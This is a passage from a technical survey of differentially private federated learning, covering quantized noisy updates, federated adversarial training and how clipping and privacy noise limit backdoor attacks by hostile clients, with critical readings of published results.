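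Kang and colleagues calculated the value at α = 1 for 2 to 64 levels. It rose with the number of levels but stayed below the Gaussian's. For the worst case they proved only that an upper bound rises with k, which doesn't show that the leakage itself does. A simpler argument applies when every level of a coarse grid also belongs to a finer one. Rounding at random to the fine grid and then to the coarse grid gives the same probabilities as rounding straight to the coarse grid, so the coarse output is a processed version of the fine output and cannot reveal more.

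To test this in training, they split 45,700 CIFAR-10 images evenly among 100 clients and trained a ResNet-18 for 150 rounds. For their membership inference attack, LiRA, they trained 64 other models without the image in question, recorded those models' losses on it, and checked whether the target model's loss was unusual by comparison. With the noise fixed, the attack was always less accurate against models trained with rounded updates than against the model trained without rounding, and its accuracy generally fell as the number of rounding levels fell.

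Fewer levels also made the model worse at classifying images. A model that has learned less usually leaks less, so some of the benefit may come from poorer learning. The stated guarantee of ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for each client can't hold against someone who sees a client's upload directly. With the experiment's values of B = 1 and a noise variance of 0.03, the standard formula gives a δ of about 0.97 at ε = 5 for a single upload.

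Noise can also increase the number of bits needed to send an update. If the entries of an update lie within ±0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a quantization grid that covers four standard deviations of noise must be about 40 times wider. Keeping the same spacing then takes five or six more bits per entry. *Enhancing Convergence, Privacy and Fairness for Wireless Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) reports such an increase. With ordinary Gaussian noise, quantizing one of its models saved nothing compared with sending all 16 bits. The paper's own mechanism counts the rounding error towards the noise required for privacy, so clients add less noise.

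### Noise that fits the grid

A client can round its update first and then add noise in whole steps, which avoids having to round Gaussian noise. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) uses binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a series of coin flips minus the expected number. With 16 flips, the noise is a whole number between −8 and 8 with a standard deviation of 2, so a client at level 5 might send 7. The privacy calculation can use the exact probabilities of these whole numbers. But if the original levels run from 0 to 15, the noisy levels run from −8 to 23, which takes five bits instead of four.

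Another solution is to make the rounding error Gaussian. The client and server share a random offset, which the client adds before rounding and the server subtracts after. This leaves an error spread evenly over one grid step. If the step size is also random, with the right distribution, the overall error is Gaussian. *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) builds such a quantizer for groups of parameters, so the standard privacy accounting for Gaussian noise applies. However, anyone who knows the offset and step size can narrow the original value down to one step, so the Gaussian guarantee holds against people who see only the decoded update, but not against a server that decodes it.

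*Layered Randomized Quantization for Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning* (2023) uses the same principle and compares it with the alternatives. Adding continuous noise and then rounding introduces two separate errors. With binomial noise, the error due to privacy grows with the square of the number of parameters, while in the layered method it grows linearly.

### Random rounding as a source of privacy

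Rounding at random between the two nearest levels doesn't provide differential privacy on its own. A value exactly on level 3 always rounds to 3, so an output of 7 reveals that the input was not at level 3. *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Youn, 2023) solves this by discarding some levels at random before rounding. The nearest remaining levels may then be far away, so distant values can produce the same output, and the method needs no added noise.

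Feng and Venkitasubramaniam (2024), in *RQP-SGD*, combine random rounding with Gaussian noise to train models whose weights are always quantized. Each step has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary DP-SGD step with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise.
2. Move each weight to the nearest of the 2ᵇ levels with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other levels, all equally likely.

In the experiments, b = 4 and the weights lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so the levels are 0.04 apart. At q = 0.7, a weight of 0.13 has a 70% chance of moving to its nearest level, 0.14, and a 2% chance of moving to each of the other 15. Every level therefore has at least a 2% chance under any dataset, and even without Gaussian noise, no level can be more than 35 times as likely under one dataset as under another. This bound corresponds to ε = ln 35 ≈ 3.6 for one weight in one step, which the Gaussian noise then reduces.

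Feng and Venkitasubramaniam compared RQP-SGD with DP-SGD followed by rounding to the nearest level. They tested both on recognizing handwritten digits and diagnosing breast cancer from 30 measurements. All the private models have a stated ε of 1, with δ = 0 for RQP-SGD and 10⁻⁷ for the others.

| Training | Cancer, logistic regression | Cancer, support vector machine | MNIST, logistic regression |
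|---|---|---|---|
| Not private, full precision | 97.4% | 98.7% | 87.3% |
| DP-SGD, full precision | 96.9% | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| DP-SGD, nearest 4-bit level | 94.3% | 69.7% | 84.3% |
| RQP-SGD, 4 bits | 95.2% | 94.7% | 84.8% |

Random rounding raised accuracy by less than a percentage point in two of the three columns. It raised the support vector machine's accuracy by 25 points (the paper's 35.84% is a relative increase), but the baseline there had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs. Too much randomness reduced accuracy, which fell to about 62.5% at q = 0.3. More bits did not help at a fixed privacy budget, because a finer grid supplied less randomness and q had to be lowered to compensate.

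The stated ε is probably too low. The proof bounds the probability ratio for a single rounded weight, but the MNIST model has more than 7,000 weights, and privacy loss accumulates across all of them. The proof also multiplies each step's privacy loss by the fraction of the data it uses, which is accurate only when that loss is small. At the experiments' settings, the standard formula raises a stated total ε of 1 to about 1.7, even for one weight. The method is also untested on neural networks, because the analysis and experiments cover only convex problems.

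### Different and changing bit widths

Clients often have different hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (Nguyen, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 devices quantizing to 2 bits and 50 to 4 bits. Each device rounds each entry of its update to the nearer of the two surrounding levels with probability e^ε₁ / (e^ε₁ + 1), where ε₁ is the privacy budget for that entry. With ε₁ = 10⁻⁶ and 159,010 parameters, the budget is about 0.16 per update. On MNIST, the method reached 70% accuracy after 20 rounds. Accuracy rose to 75% when reliable updates got more weight, and to 80% when the number of participating devices of each kind was also optimized. Rounding with added Laplace noise reached 41%.

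These accuracies do not show that privacy can be achieved with little loss of accuracy, because the guarantee applies only when the two values being compared lie between the same two levels. If an entry lies between levels 3 and 4 for one dataset and between 4 and 5 for its neighbour, an output of 5 rules out the first dataset, which no finite ε allows. At ε₁ = 10⁻⁶, the choice between the two levels is practically a fair coin toss, so it carries almost no information. The model must therefore have learned mostly from which pair of levels each entry fell between, which the guarantee does not protect. In the two optimized versions, accuracy also stayed about the same when Nguyen and colleagues raised ε₁ by a factor of 32.

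Other methods change the precision during training. *Adaptive Quantization and Differential Privacy Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets the number of quantization levels according to the variance of the gradients and the model's progress. It reports that convolutional networks trained on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, with fewer than 4 bits and privacy budgets as low as 1.0, approach the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging. *Quantization in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists a similar combination and notes that quantization and privacy noise both reduce accuracy.

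*Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (Zhang, Kui and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the grid step during training, so the rounding error diminishes and training on convex problems converges to the exact solution. The paper proves a privacy guarantee that holds over unlimited rounds, with ε = 0 and some δ below 1, whereas an earlier method's per-round guarantee became worthless over time. But when ε = 0, all the protection depends on δ, so a large δ offers little privacy.

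### The accuracy of private low-bit training

Rounding updates leaves the gradient calculation in full precision. *DPQuant* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied 4-bit arithmetic inside the network during DP-SGD, intended to speed up training. On a dataset of German traffic signs, running all of a ResNet18's convolutions in 4 bits reduced accuracy by about 1% in ordinary training and by up to 5% in private training. The choice of layers to quantize also mattered much more in private training. Across the paper's experiments, a bad choice could reduce accuracy by up to 40%.

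Gao and colleagues suggest that privacy noise makes the rounding error larger, so that quantization harms a private network more than an ordinary one. In the ResNet18's first layer, the noise on each weight was on average 32 times the size of the clipped gradient. Such noise shifts the weights, and the gradients at the next step were about twice as large as in ordinary training. A grid that has to cover values twice as large has twice the spacing, which quadruples the variance of the rounding error. Their derivation treats an upper limit on the gradients' growth as the actual growth, so the measured doubling is the better evidence.

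DPQuant changes which layers use 4 bits after every pass over the data, favouring layers where rounding does little harm. Measuring that harm requires private data, so DPQuant clips the measurements, adds noise and counts them against the privacy budget, using only a small part of it. The table compares DPQuant with keeping the same 4-bit layers throughout.

| Network and dataset | Share of layers in 4 bits | ε ≈ 4: fixed layers | ε ≈ 4: DPQuant | ε ≈ 7 to 8: fixed layers | ε ≈ 7 to 8: DPQuant |
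|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 61.1% | 61.2% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 50% | 42.3% | 49.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 90% | 37.9% | 39.5% | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| ResNet50, traffic signs | 50% | 38.8% | 42.1% | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| ResNet50, traffic signs | 90% | 24.8% | 29.0% | 47.4% | 59.9% |

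The accuracy lost to low precision varies widely. With a fixed set of quantized layers and the larger privacy budget, quantizing 90% of layers instead of 50% lowered accuracy by two points for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and by almost 29 points for ResNet50 on traffic signs. DPQuant recovered part of the loss. Its speed-up of 1.75 to 2.21 times is an estimate, because Gao and colleagues had no hardware that could run the 4-bit operations.

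In low-bit private training, if one rounding range is computed over a whole batch, a single image with large activations changes the rounding, and therefore the gradients, of all the others. Clipping does not limit that influence because it bounds only the size of each example's own gradient. DP-SGD rules out batch normalization for the same reason. Each example therefore needs its own range, or the range must be public.

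### Does a private model tolerate rounding after training?

Privacy noise and rounding a finished model both add error to the weights, so we can compare the sizes of those errors directly. Suppose DP-SGD has left noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. Rounding to 8 bits adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.002, which raises the standard deviation of the total error by 2.5%. Rounding to 4 bits adds an error of about 0.038, nearly four times the privacy noise. This calculation assumes the two errors are independent and doesn't measure how sensitive the network is to either.

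That sensitivity depends on how training ends. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracks language models of up to 32 billion parameters through training. Its "robustness" means tolerance of rounding. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly constant for most of training, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell at the end. In smaller models trained to test this, keeping the learning rate higher reduced the damage. Averaging the weights of several models also helped, and both effects seem to come from flatter minima.

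None of these language models was trained privately, so applying the results to DP-SGD is an inference. Hussain and Fang found that DP-SGD usually kept sharpness lower than ordinary training, which might make private models easier to round. Averaging the weights from several steps of one private run might also help, without weakening the privacy guarantee, which already covers the weights at every step.

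None of the studies of noise and rounding discussed here measured adversarial robustness. Kang et al. and *Bits for Privacy* used membership inference, and Nguyen et al. tried to reconstruct training images from updates.

In principle, rounding could undo some of the harm that noise does to robustness. In the linear digit classifier described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight let an attacker lower the score by an extra 0.63. A 3-bit grid from −0.12 to 0.12 has a spacing of 0.034, so if zero is on the grid, every weight smaller than 0.017 in magnitude rounds to zero. This removes the noise from more than 90% of the useless weights and leaves the useful ones near 0.1. The remaining noise lets the attacker lower the score by only about 0.23, and an image that scored 0.5 keeps its correct label. An 8-bit grid over the same range would leave almost all the noise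 in place. But real networks also have small weights that matter, and rounding would remove those too.

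## Does adversarial training still work when the data are spread over clients?

Adversarial training works in federated learning, but usually less well than on pooled data, and it can fail when each client holds only one or two classes. Federation itself causes these problems, even without privacy noise or quantization. Several remedies recover a few points of robust accuracy, but some rely on private information that a differentially private system would have to account for.

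### When every client attacks its own model

In federated adversarial training, each client trains on images altered to fool its own copy of the model. If every client took a single plain gradient step per round on all its data, the clients would all attack the same weights, and the average of their steps would equal one step of training on the pooled data. The two methods diverge from the second local step because each client then attacks weights that no other client has.

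Client drift is the distance between a client's weights and the average. Uneven data increase it even without attacks, and adversarial training can increase it further. If a client's photos are nearly all cats and dogs, its model mostly confuses those two, so PGD tends to find changes that make the model mistake one for the other. The model gets little training against changes that would make it classify a cat as a truck. A client with trucks and ships learns different defences, and averaging the two models may preserve neither client's defences.

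*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that drift on an uneven split of CIFAR-10 grew with the strength of the attack used in training. Robust accuracy also declined late in federated training, but not in pooled training. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that one client's model had lower clean and robust accuracy on the client's rare classes than on its common ones.

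Adversarial training can hurt when the data are spread very unevenly over clients. *RobQFL* (2025) varied how many clients trained adversarially in a federation of quantum models. Adversarial training helped when the data were spread evenly, but when each client held few labels, the federation with no adversarial training consistently did best. The paper's explanation is that the clients' updates conflict and partly cancel, and that adversarial training makes the conflict worse.

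### The gap in the first study

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) were the first to compare federated with pooled adversarial training. They divided each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round, and made half of each training batch adversarial.

| Dataset | γ | Pooled: clean | Federated: clean | Pooled: robust | Federated: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
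| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 80.4% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 70.3% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by two to three points on two datasets and by eleven on Fashion-MNIST. Client drift is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because the Fashion-MNIST clients sent updates after every batch and their models had little time to diverge. These clients used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step using the client's own past gradients, so averaging their steps did not give the same step as training on the pooled data. That may have contributed to the gap, but the study does not isolate the cause.

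A more realistic test used FE-MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users. With three users training per round, the model failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial. Zizzo and colleagues got it to converge by making 10% of the examples adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300. The model reached a clean accuracy of 72.3% and a robust accuracy of 33.7%, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for pooled adversarial training. Ordinary federated averaging reached 82.6% and 0%.

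Pooled training on FE-MNIST had the same convergence problem, so uneven data were not the only difficulty. The robust accuracies are also too high, since all the FE-MNIST models lost a further 10% to 20% when attacked with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts. The gap of 3.5 points is therefore uncertain.

The result also depended on tuning the share of adversarial examples and the round at which it changed. Jumping to other shares after 200 rounds gave robust accuracies as low as 27.7%, and delaying the jump to round 400 slowed convergence considerably. Zizzo and colleagues note that such careful tuning is not feasible in every federation, because the data are not readily accessible. In a private federation, every trial on private data would also use privacy budget.

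### Giving some clients more weight

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Slack Federated Adversarial Training or SFAT, changes only the averaging:

1. Each client sends its weights and its average loss on its adversarial examples.
2. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data and sorts the results.
3. It multiplies the averaging weights of the clients with the smallest results by (1 + α)/(1 − α), where α is a number from 0 to just below 1, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

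In most of the experiments α was 1/11, which makes the factor 1.2. If one of five equal clients is favoured, its weight rises from 20% to 23.1% and the weight of each of the others falls to 19.2%. Zhu and colleagues treat a high adversarial loss as a sign that local attacks have biased the client's model, so giving that client less weight should reduce the conflict when the models are averaged.

To make the data uneven, they divided the classes equally among K clients. Each client received (100 − (K − 1)s)% of the images in its own classes and s% of the images in every other client's classes. With five clients and s = 2, for example, each client would hold 92% of the images in two classes and 2% of those in the other eight. The table compares SFAT with plain federated adversarial training on uneven data. Scaffold is a variant of federated averaging that corrects for drift, and AutoAttack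 is the stronger suite of attacks described earlier.

| Dataset and averaging | Clean: plain | Clean: SFAT | PGD: plain | PGD: SFAT | AutoAttack: plain | AutoAttack: SFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 58.1% | 63.4% | 32.6% | 37.1% | 29.2% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Scaffold | 61.4% | 63.2% | 34.1% | 37.3% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 34.6% | 35.7% | 15.4% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
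| House numbers, standard | 91.5% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 68.9% |

On CIFAR-10 with standard averaging, SFAT gained 4.6 points under PGD but only 2.5 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is the better estimate of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, SFAT gained almost nothing under AutoAttack.

Two further tests support the view that drift causes the damage. Favouring the clients with the highest losses made the model worse, and applying SFAT's rule to ordinary federated training lowered clean accuracy. The rule's benefit therefore seems specific to adversarial training. The theory provides weaker support, because SFAT minimizes a lower bound on the adversarial loss, and reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the loss falls.

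The rule also gives less influence to clients whose data are hardest to defend. In one experiment, the favoured client kept changing, which limits the unfairness, but a client with unusual data could still lose influence over many rounds.

SFAT needs changes before it can be private. The loss each client reports comes from private data, so it needs its own noise. Giving a client more weight also lets it move the average further, so a client-level guarantee needs more noise in the average. A hostile client could also gain weight by reporting a falsely low loss.

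### Giving some images more weight

Zhang and colleagues change the clients' training instead. Their method, Decision Boundary based Federated Adversarial Training or DBFAT, counts how many PGD steps dᵢ it takes to make the local model misclassify image i. A low count means that the image lies close to the decision boundary. The weight of each image in a batch is

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)

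For four images that need 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps, the weights are 0.94, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.38, so training concentrates on the images that are easiest to attack. The loss for each image is then

ρᵢ · L(w, x′, y) + β · KL( p_local(x′) ‖ p_global(x) )

The first term is the usual adversarial loss at the altered image x′. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, to pull the local model's prediction on the altered image towards the global model's prediction on the original. The global model is trained across many clients, so it should be better at recognizing classes that are rare on this client.

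The experiments used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues drew each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which leaves some clients with no images of some classes. The attack size was 0.031, or about 8/255. TRADES and AVMixup are other forms of adversarial training that aim to lose less accuracy on clean images.

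| Training | Even: clean | Even: PGD | Even: AutoAttack | Uneven: clean | Uneven: PGD | Uneven: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 58.8% | 26.1% | 22.1% | 15.3% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| TRADES | 68.6% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 46.3% | 22.1% | 17.9% |
| AVMixup | 70.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 24.3% | 19.4% |
| DBFAT | 72.2% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 27.0% | 21.2% |

DBFAT's very large lead over plain adversarial training on uneven data is probably inflated by a failed baseline run. Elsewhere in the same paper, plain adversarial training on uneven data has a clean accuracy of 46.8% and an average robust accuracy of 26.8% over four attacks. DBFAT's lead over AVMixup, four points on clean images and about two under AutoAttack, is a safer estimate of the benefit. Even with DBFAT, uneven data lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by three.

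The weighting formula, as printed, is very unlikely to have produced the reported benefit with ordinary batch sizes. The average weight in a batch of m images is always 1 − 1/m. In a batch of 128 with step counts spread evenly from 1 to 10, every weight lies between about 0.986 and 0.999, so the images count almost equally. Yet removing the weighting reportedly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.2% to 48.4% and average robust accuracy from 27.8% to 25.9%. The experiments may have used very small batches, or the code may have rescaled the weights.

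The same formula conflicts with example-level privacy because each weight depends on the step counts of the whole batch, which is incompatible with DP-SGD. Dividing dᵢ by a fixed number, such as the maximum number of steps, would solve this. The global-model term does not cause this problem if the global model is already private. Both terms are compatible with client-level privacy.

### Passing images or perturbations between clients

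When each client has only one class, a more direct remedy is to give it examples of the others. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each holding one class. Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack were both 11%, barely better than guessing. When every client also received 500 images of each class, they rose to 67% and 48%.

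Each client received 5,000 shared images and only about 4,000 of its own from the remaining data, so more than half of its training set was balanced. A follow-up, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025), varied the amount of shared data with five clients holding two classes each. Robust accuracy against FGSM was 24.5% with no sharing, 50.9% when each client received 10% of the shared pool, and 56.2% when each received all of it, so the first 10% produced most of the gain.

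These robust accuracies are too high to compare with other papers' results. Dang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images after the attack, which disrupts the attacker's changes, and the attacks did not account for this noise. With ten clients and evenly distributed data, their model scored 66% on clean images and 77% under PGD, but a valid attack cannot raise accuracy. The jump in clean accuracy from 11% to 67% is better evidence that sharing helps, because it does not depend on the attack.

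If the shared images come from private records, however, sharing them exposes those records. Adding enough noise to protect the images would make them unrecognizable. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so releasing it with Laplace noise at ε = 3 would require a noise scale of 3,072 / 3 = 1,024 per value. As noted earlier, sharing adversarial copies of private images is no safer.

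*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposes EFAT, a method that avoids sharing private images. The server gives each client part of a public dataset. Each client uses its own model to make adversarial versions of its public images and exchanges them with the other clients, so every client trains against attacks from several models. On CIFAR-10 with 10% public data, EFAT raised accuracy under black-box PGD from 61.8% to 68.4% on an even split and from 59.8% to 68.4% on the most uneven split.

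EFAT's gains were similar on even and uneven data, and the baseline's clean accuracy was about 73% on both splits. Unevenness had done the baseline little harm, so the gains do not show that EFAT solves the problem of uneven data. Luo and colleagues also tested no white-box attacks, which any client could mount because it has the global model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) found that transfer attacks on undefended models tend to be slightly less effective when data are uneven, because the attacker's and victim's data differ more. A good score against transfer attacks on uneven data may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

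Exchanging adversarial examples can leak private information even when the original images are public, because each client computes the perturbations from a model trained on its private data. One FGSM example reveals the signs of up to 3,072 gradient values, and a client may send thousands of examples. If the client trained with DP-SGD, its local model is already differentially private, and using it to attack public images consumes no further privacy budget. If only the server adds noise, after averaging, that noise does not protect the exchanged examples, which need their own privacy guarantee.

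### Noise added by the clients

Local differential privacy protects clients even from the server, because each client randomizes its data or update before sending it. The guarantee has the same form as before, with δ = 0, but it must hold for any two possible inputs, not only for neighbouring datasets. The model usually ends up with more noise than when a trusted server adds it. If 100 clients each add noise with standard deviation s to their uploads, the average contains noise with standard deviation s/10. If a trusted server adds the same noise once to the sum, the average contains noise with standard deviation s/100.

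*Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Han, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) argues that adding noise to training images for privacy can either help or harm robustness. It compares the noise to the perturbations used in adversarial training. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 0.3 away from a training image. Noise of size 0.1 leaves the label correct and trains the model to give the same answer for all images close to the original. Noise of size 0.5 can turn the image into one of the other class without changing its label, so the model learns wrong answers. At sizes in between, some noisy examples help and others harm. As ε falls and the noise grows, robustness should therefore rise, level off and then decline.

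Han and colleagues also prove that a mechanism is locally private exactly when it meets their definition of robustness. But that definition is the same as the one for local privacy, because it puts no limit on the distance between the two inputs being compared. The stability it requires is hardly useful as robustness. A classifier that satisfied it at ε = 1 and answered "cat" for a cat photo 90% of the time would have to answer "cat" at least 33% of the time for every other image.

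The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show the predicted rise and fall. However, they used only one-step FGSM, without adversarial training, and measured robustness as 1 divided by the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the attack. This measure favors less confident models. With two classes, a model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 99% to 1% scores 0.2, while one that falls from 55% to 45% scores 50, even though the attack fools both. Some of the apparent benefit of moderate noise may therefore be lower confidence.

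The argument also applies best to noise added to the images. Noise added to the updates ends up in the weights, where it can help an attacker, as in the earlier linear example. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even image noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. The harm at very small ε is easier to believe than the benefit at moderate ε, and the theory does not predict the ε at which noise switches from helping to hurting.

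### Weak devices

Adversarial training needs large networks, and many phones and sensors lack the memory to train them. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at MLSys 2025) divides the network into modules and trains them one after another. Each module gets a temporary output layer, so a client can train it without holding the later modules in memory.

The first module trains on altered images, and each later module trains on altered versions of the features it receives from the previous one. A penalty on large feature values helps limit how far an attack can move them. The server adjusts the size of the feature attack according to the ratio of clean to robust accuracy. Clients with spare memory train several modules at once.

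Tang and colleagues tested adversarial training with 100 clients, each with 80% of its data from about a fifth of the classes. On CIFAR-10, their method, FedProphet, cut the memory needed to train a VGG16 from 302 MB to about 60 MB. It reached 77.8% clean accuracy and 59.2% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 79.7% and 56.8% for training the whole network at once. A small network that used as little memory reached 66.6% and 54.3%.

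Despite uneven data, even the ordinary federated training in this comparison did much better under PGD than any of the CIFAR-10 models that Zhu and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues tested. The network and training settings can evidently matter more than the averaging rule.

Other methods save computation or bandwidth. *SAFE* (2026), designed for brain-computer interfaces, uses one-step FGSM examples, which take far less computation than PGD examples but may reduce robustness. In Dang and colleagues' 2025 tests on pooled data, a network trained on FGSM examples scored 27.3% under FGSM, while one trained on PGD examples scored 47.1%. *Lorica* (2025) has clients fine-tune and send small low-rank additions to the weights, which makes uploads smaller without rounding the values.

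The main experiments in *FedProphet* include neither privacy noise nor low-bit weights, and neither does Dang and colleagues' 2025 study. Training one module at a time, as FedProphet does, could suit DP-SGD, because per-example gradients would take less memory for one module than for the whole network. But FedProphet's clients also send the server their validation accuracy and the size of their feature changes. These values are computed from private data, so a private version would have to add noise to them and count their release toward the privacy budget.

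## What if the attacker is one of the clients?

A hostile client can corrupt the model during training, so it doesn't need to alter the finished model's inputs. Clipping and noise can make a model easier to fool with altered inputs, but they also limit how far any one client can change the model. Rounding each update to one bit has a similar effect. However, someone other than the attacker has to enforce these limits, and the noise added to protect clients' privacy can also hide an attack.

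Some attackers want to ruin the model's accuracy in general. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's answer on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, such as a small mark, and work normally on the rest. Backdoors are harder to notice because accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes.

### How much can a few clients change?

Plain federated averaging sets no limit on a client's influence. Suppose 24 equally weighted clients take part in a late round, and 23 of them send changes close to zero. The remaining client can move a model weight by 0.5 by sending a change of 24 × 0.5 = 12. If the server clips every update to a length of at most 0.24 before averaging, that client can move the average by at most 0.01 in that round. It can try again in later rounds, but honest clients have time to undo the damage, and any noise the server adds partly masks the remaining effect.

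Differential privacy turns this into a bound on the attacker's success. Take a client-level guarantee with δ = 0, and let Dₖ be the federation's data after k clients have replaced theirs with something hostile. Replacing one client at a time gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ in which each is a neighbour of the next. The guarantee applies to every link, so the factors multiply:

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

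S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the models that contain a certain backdoor. At ε = 1, one hostile client can make such an outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and five can make it at most e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. If honest training would produce the harmful outcome with probability 0.1%, five hostile clients can raise that to at most 14.8%. If that probability is 1%, the bound is 148%, which rules out nothing. With seven hostile clients, the bound exceeds 100% in both cases.

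In practice, guarantees are usually even weaker. A non-zero δ adds a term that also grows with k, about 86δ for five clients at ε = 1. If the developer calculated ε for adding or removing a client, corrupting one counts as two changes, because an honest client leaves and a hostile one joins, and the factor for five clients becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An example-level guarantee counts poisoned examples instead of clients, so a single client with 600 examples can make the bound too weak to be useful. For the same reason, the bound doesn't help in a federation like Usynin and colleagues', where the train-time attacker held at least a tenth of the data.

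### Tests against backdoors

Measured protection can be much better than the bound. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares central privacy, where a trusted server adds the noise and ε covers a whole client, with local privacy, where each client runs DP-SGD and ε covers only a single example.

The main test used 2,400 clients with 100 handwritten digits each. In each of 300 rounds, the server picked 24 clients, one of which was hostile.

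| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, limit 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, limit 5, with a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping, limit 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone, but on the digits this holds only for the looser clipping limit. With the tighter limit of 3, clipping stopped the backdoor almost as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and kept about 12 points more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, central privacy at ε = 2.8 cut backdoor success from 90% to 8%. Clipping cut it to 26%, but they tried only one limit there. Some of the gains also came from models that had learned very little. In classifying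 tweets as positive or negative, central privacy cut backdoor success from 95% to 15%, but clean accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, when guessing would give about 50%.

Clipping without noise offers almost no privacy, however. On CIFAR-100, a hostile client's active membership inference attack was correct 75% of the time with no defence and 74% with clipping. Central differential privacy at ε = 5.8 reduced this to 52% but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. Defending against both membership inference and backdoors therefore requires noise, even if clipping provides most of the protection against backdoors.

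The defence was weaker against more attackers, but it still helped. When 10 of 100 clients were hostile and all took part in every round, central privacy at ε = 3 reduced backdoor success on the digits from 67% to 20%. The group bound at these values allows a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion, so the formal guarantee cannot explain the protection. Clipping and noise happened to work against this attack, but a better one might get past them.

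Another weakness of local differential privacy is that it relies on hostile clients to clip their own updates and add noise to them. When hostile clients skipped both steps while honest clients applied them, backdoors succeeded more often than with no defence. This is probably because the honest updates became weaker and noisier while the hostile ones kept their full strength.

### Certified predictions

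Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used the group bound to prove that k hostile clients cannot change a given prediction, whatever attack they choose. Private training is random, so they work with the average confidence over many possible training runs. Let F_A be the average confidence in the leading class and F_B that in the runner-up. With δ = 0, the attackers can lower F_A by a factor of at most e^(kε) and raise F_B by the same factor. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

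k < ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε)

With confidences of 90% and 10% and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.2, so the prediction is safe from two hostile clients. At ε = 0.1, the same confidences would give 11. But more privacy requires more noise. If the noise reduced the confidences to 54% and 46%, the result would be 0.8, too low to protect against even one client. The best ε is therefore an intermediate value.

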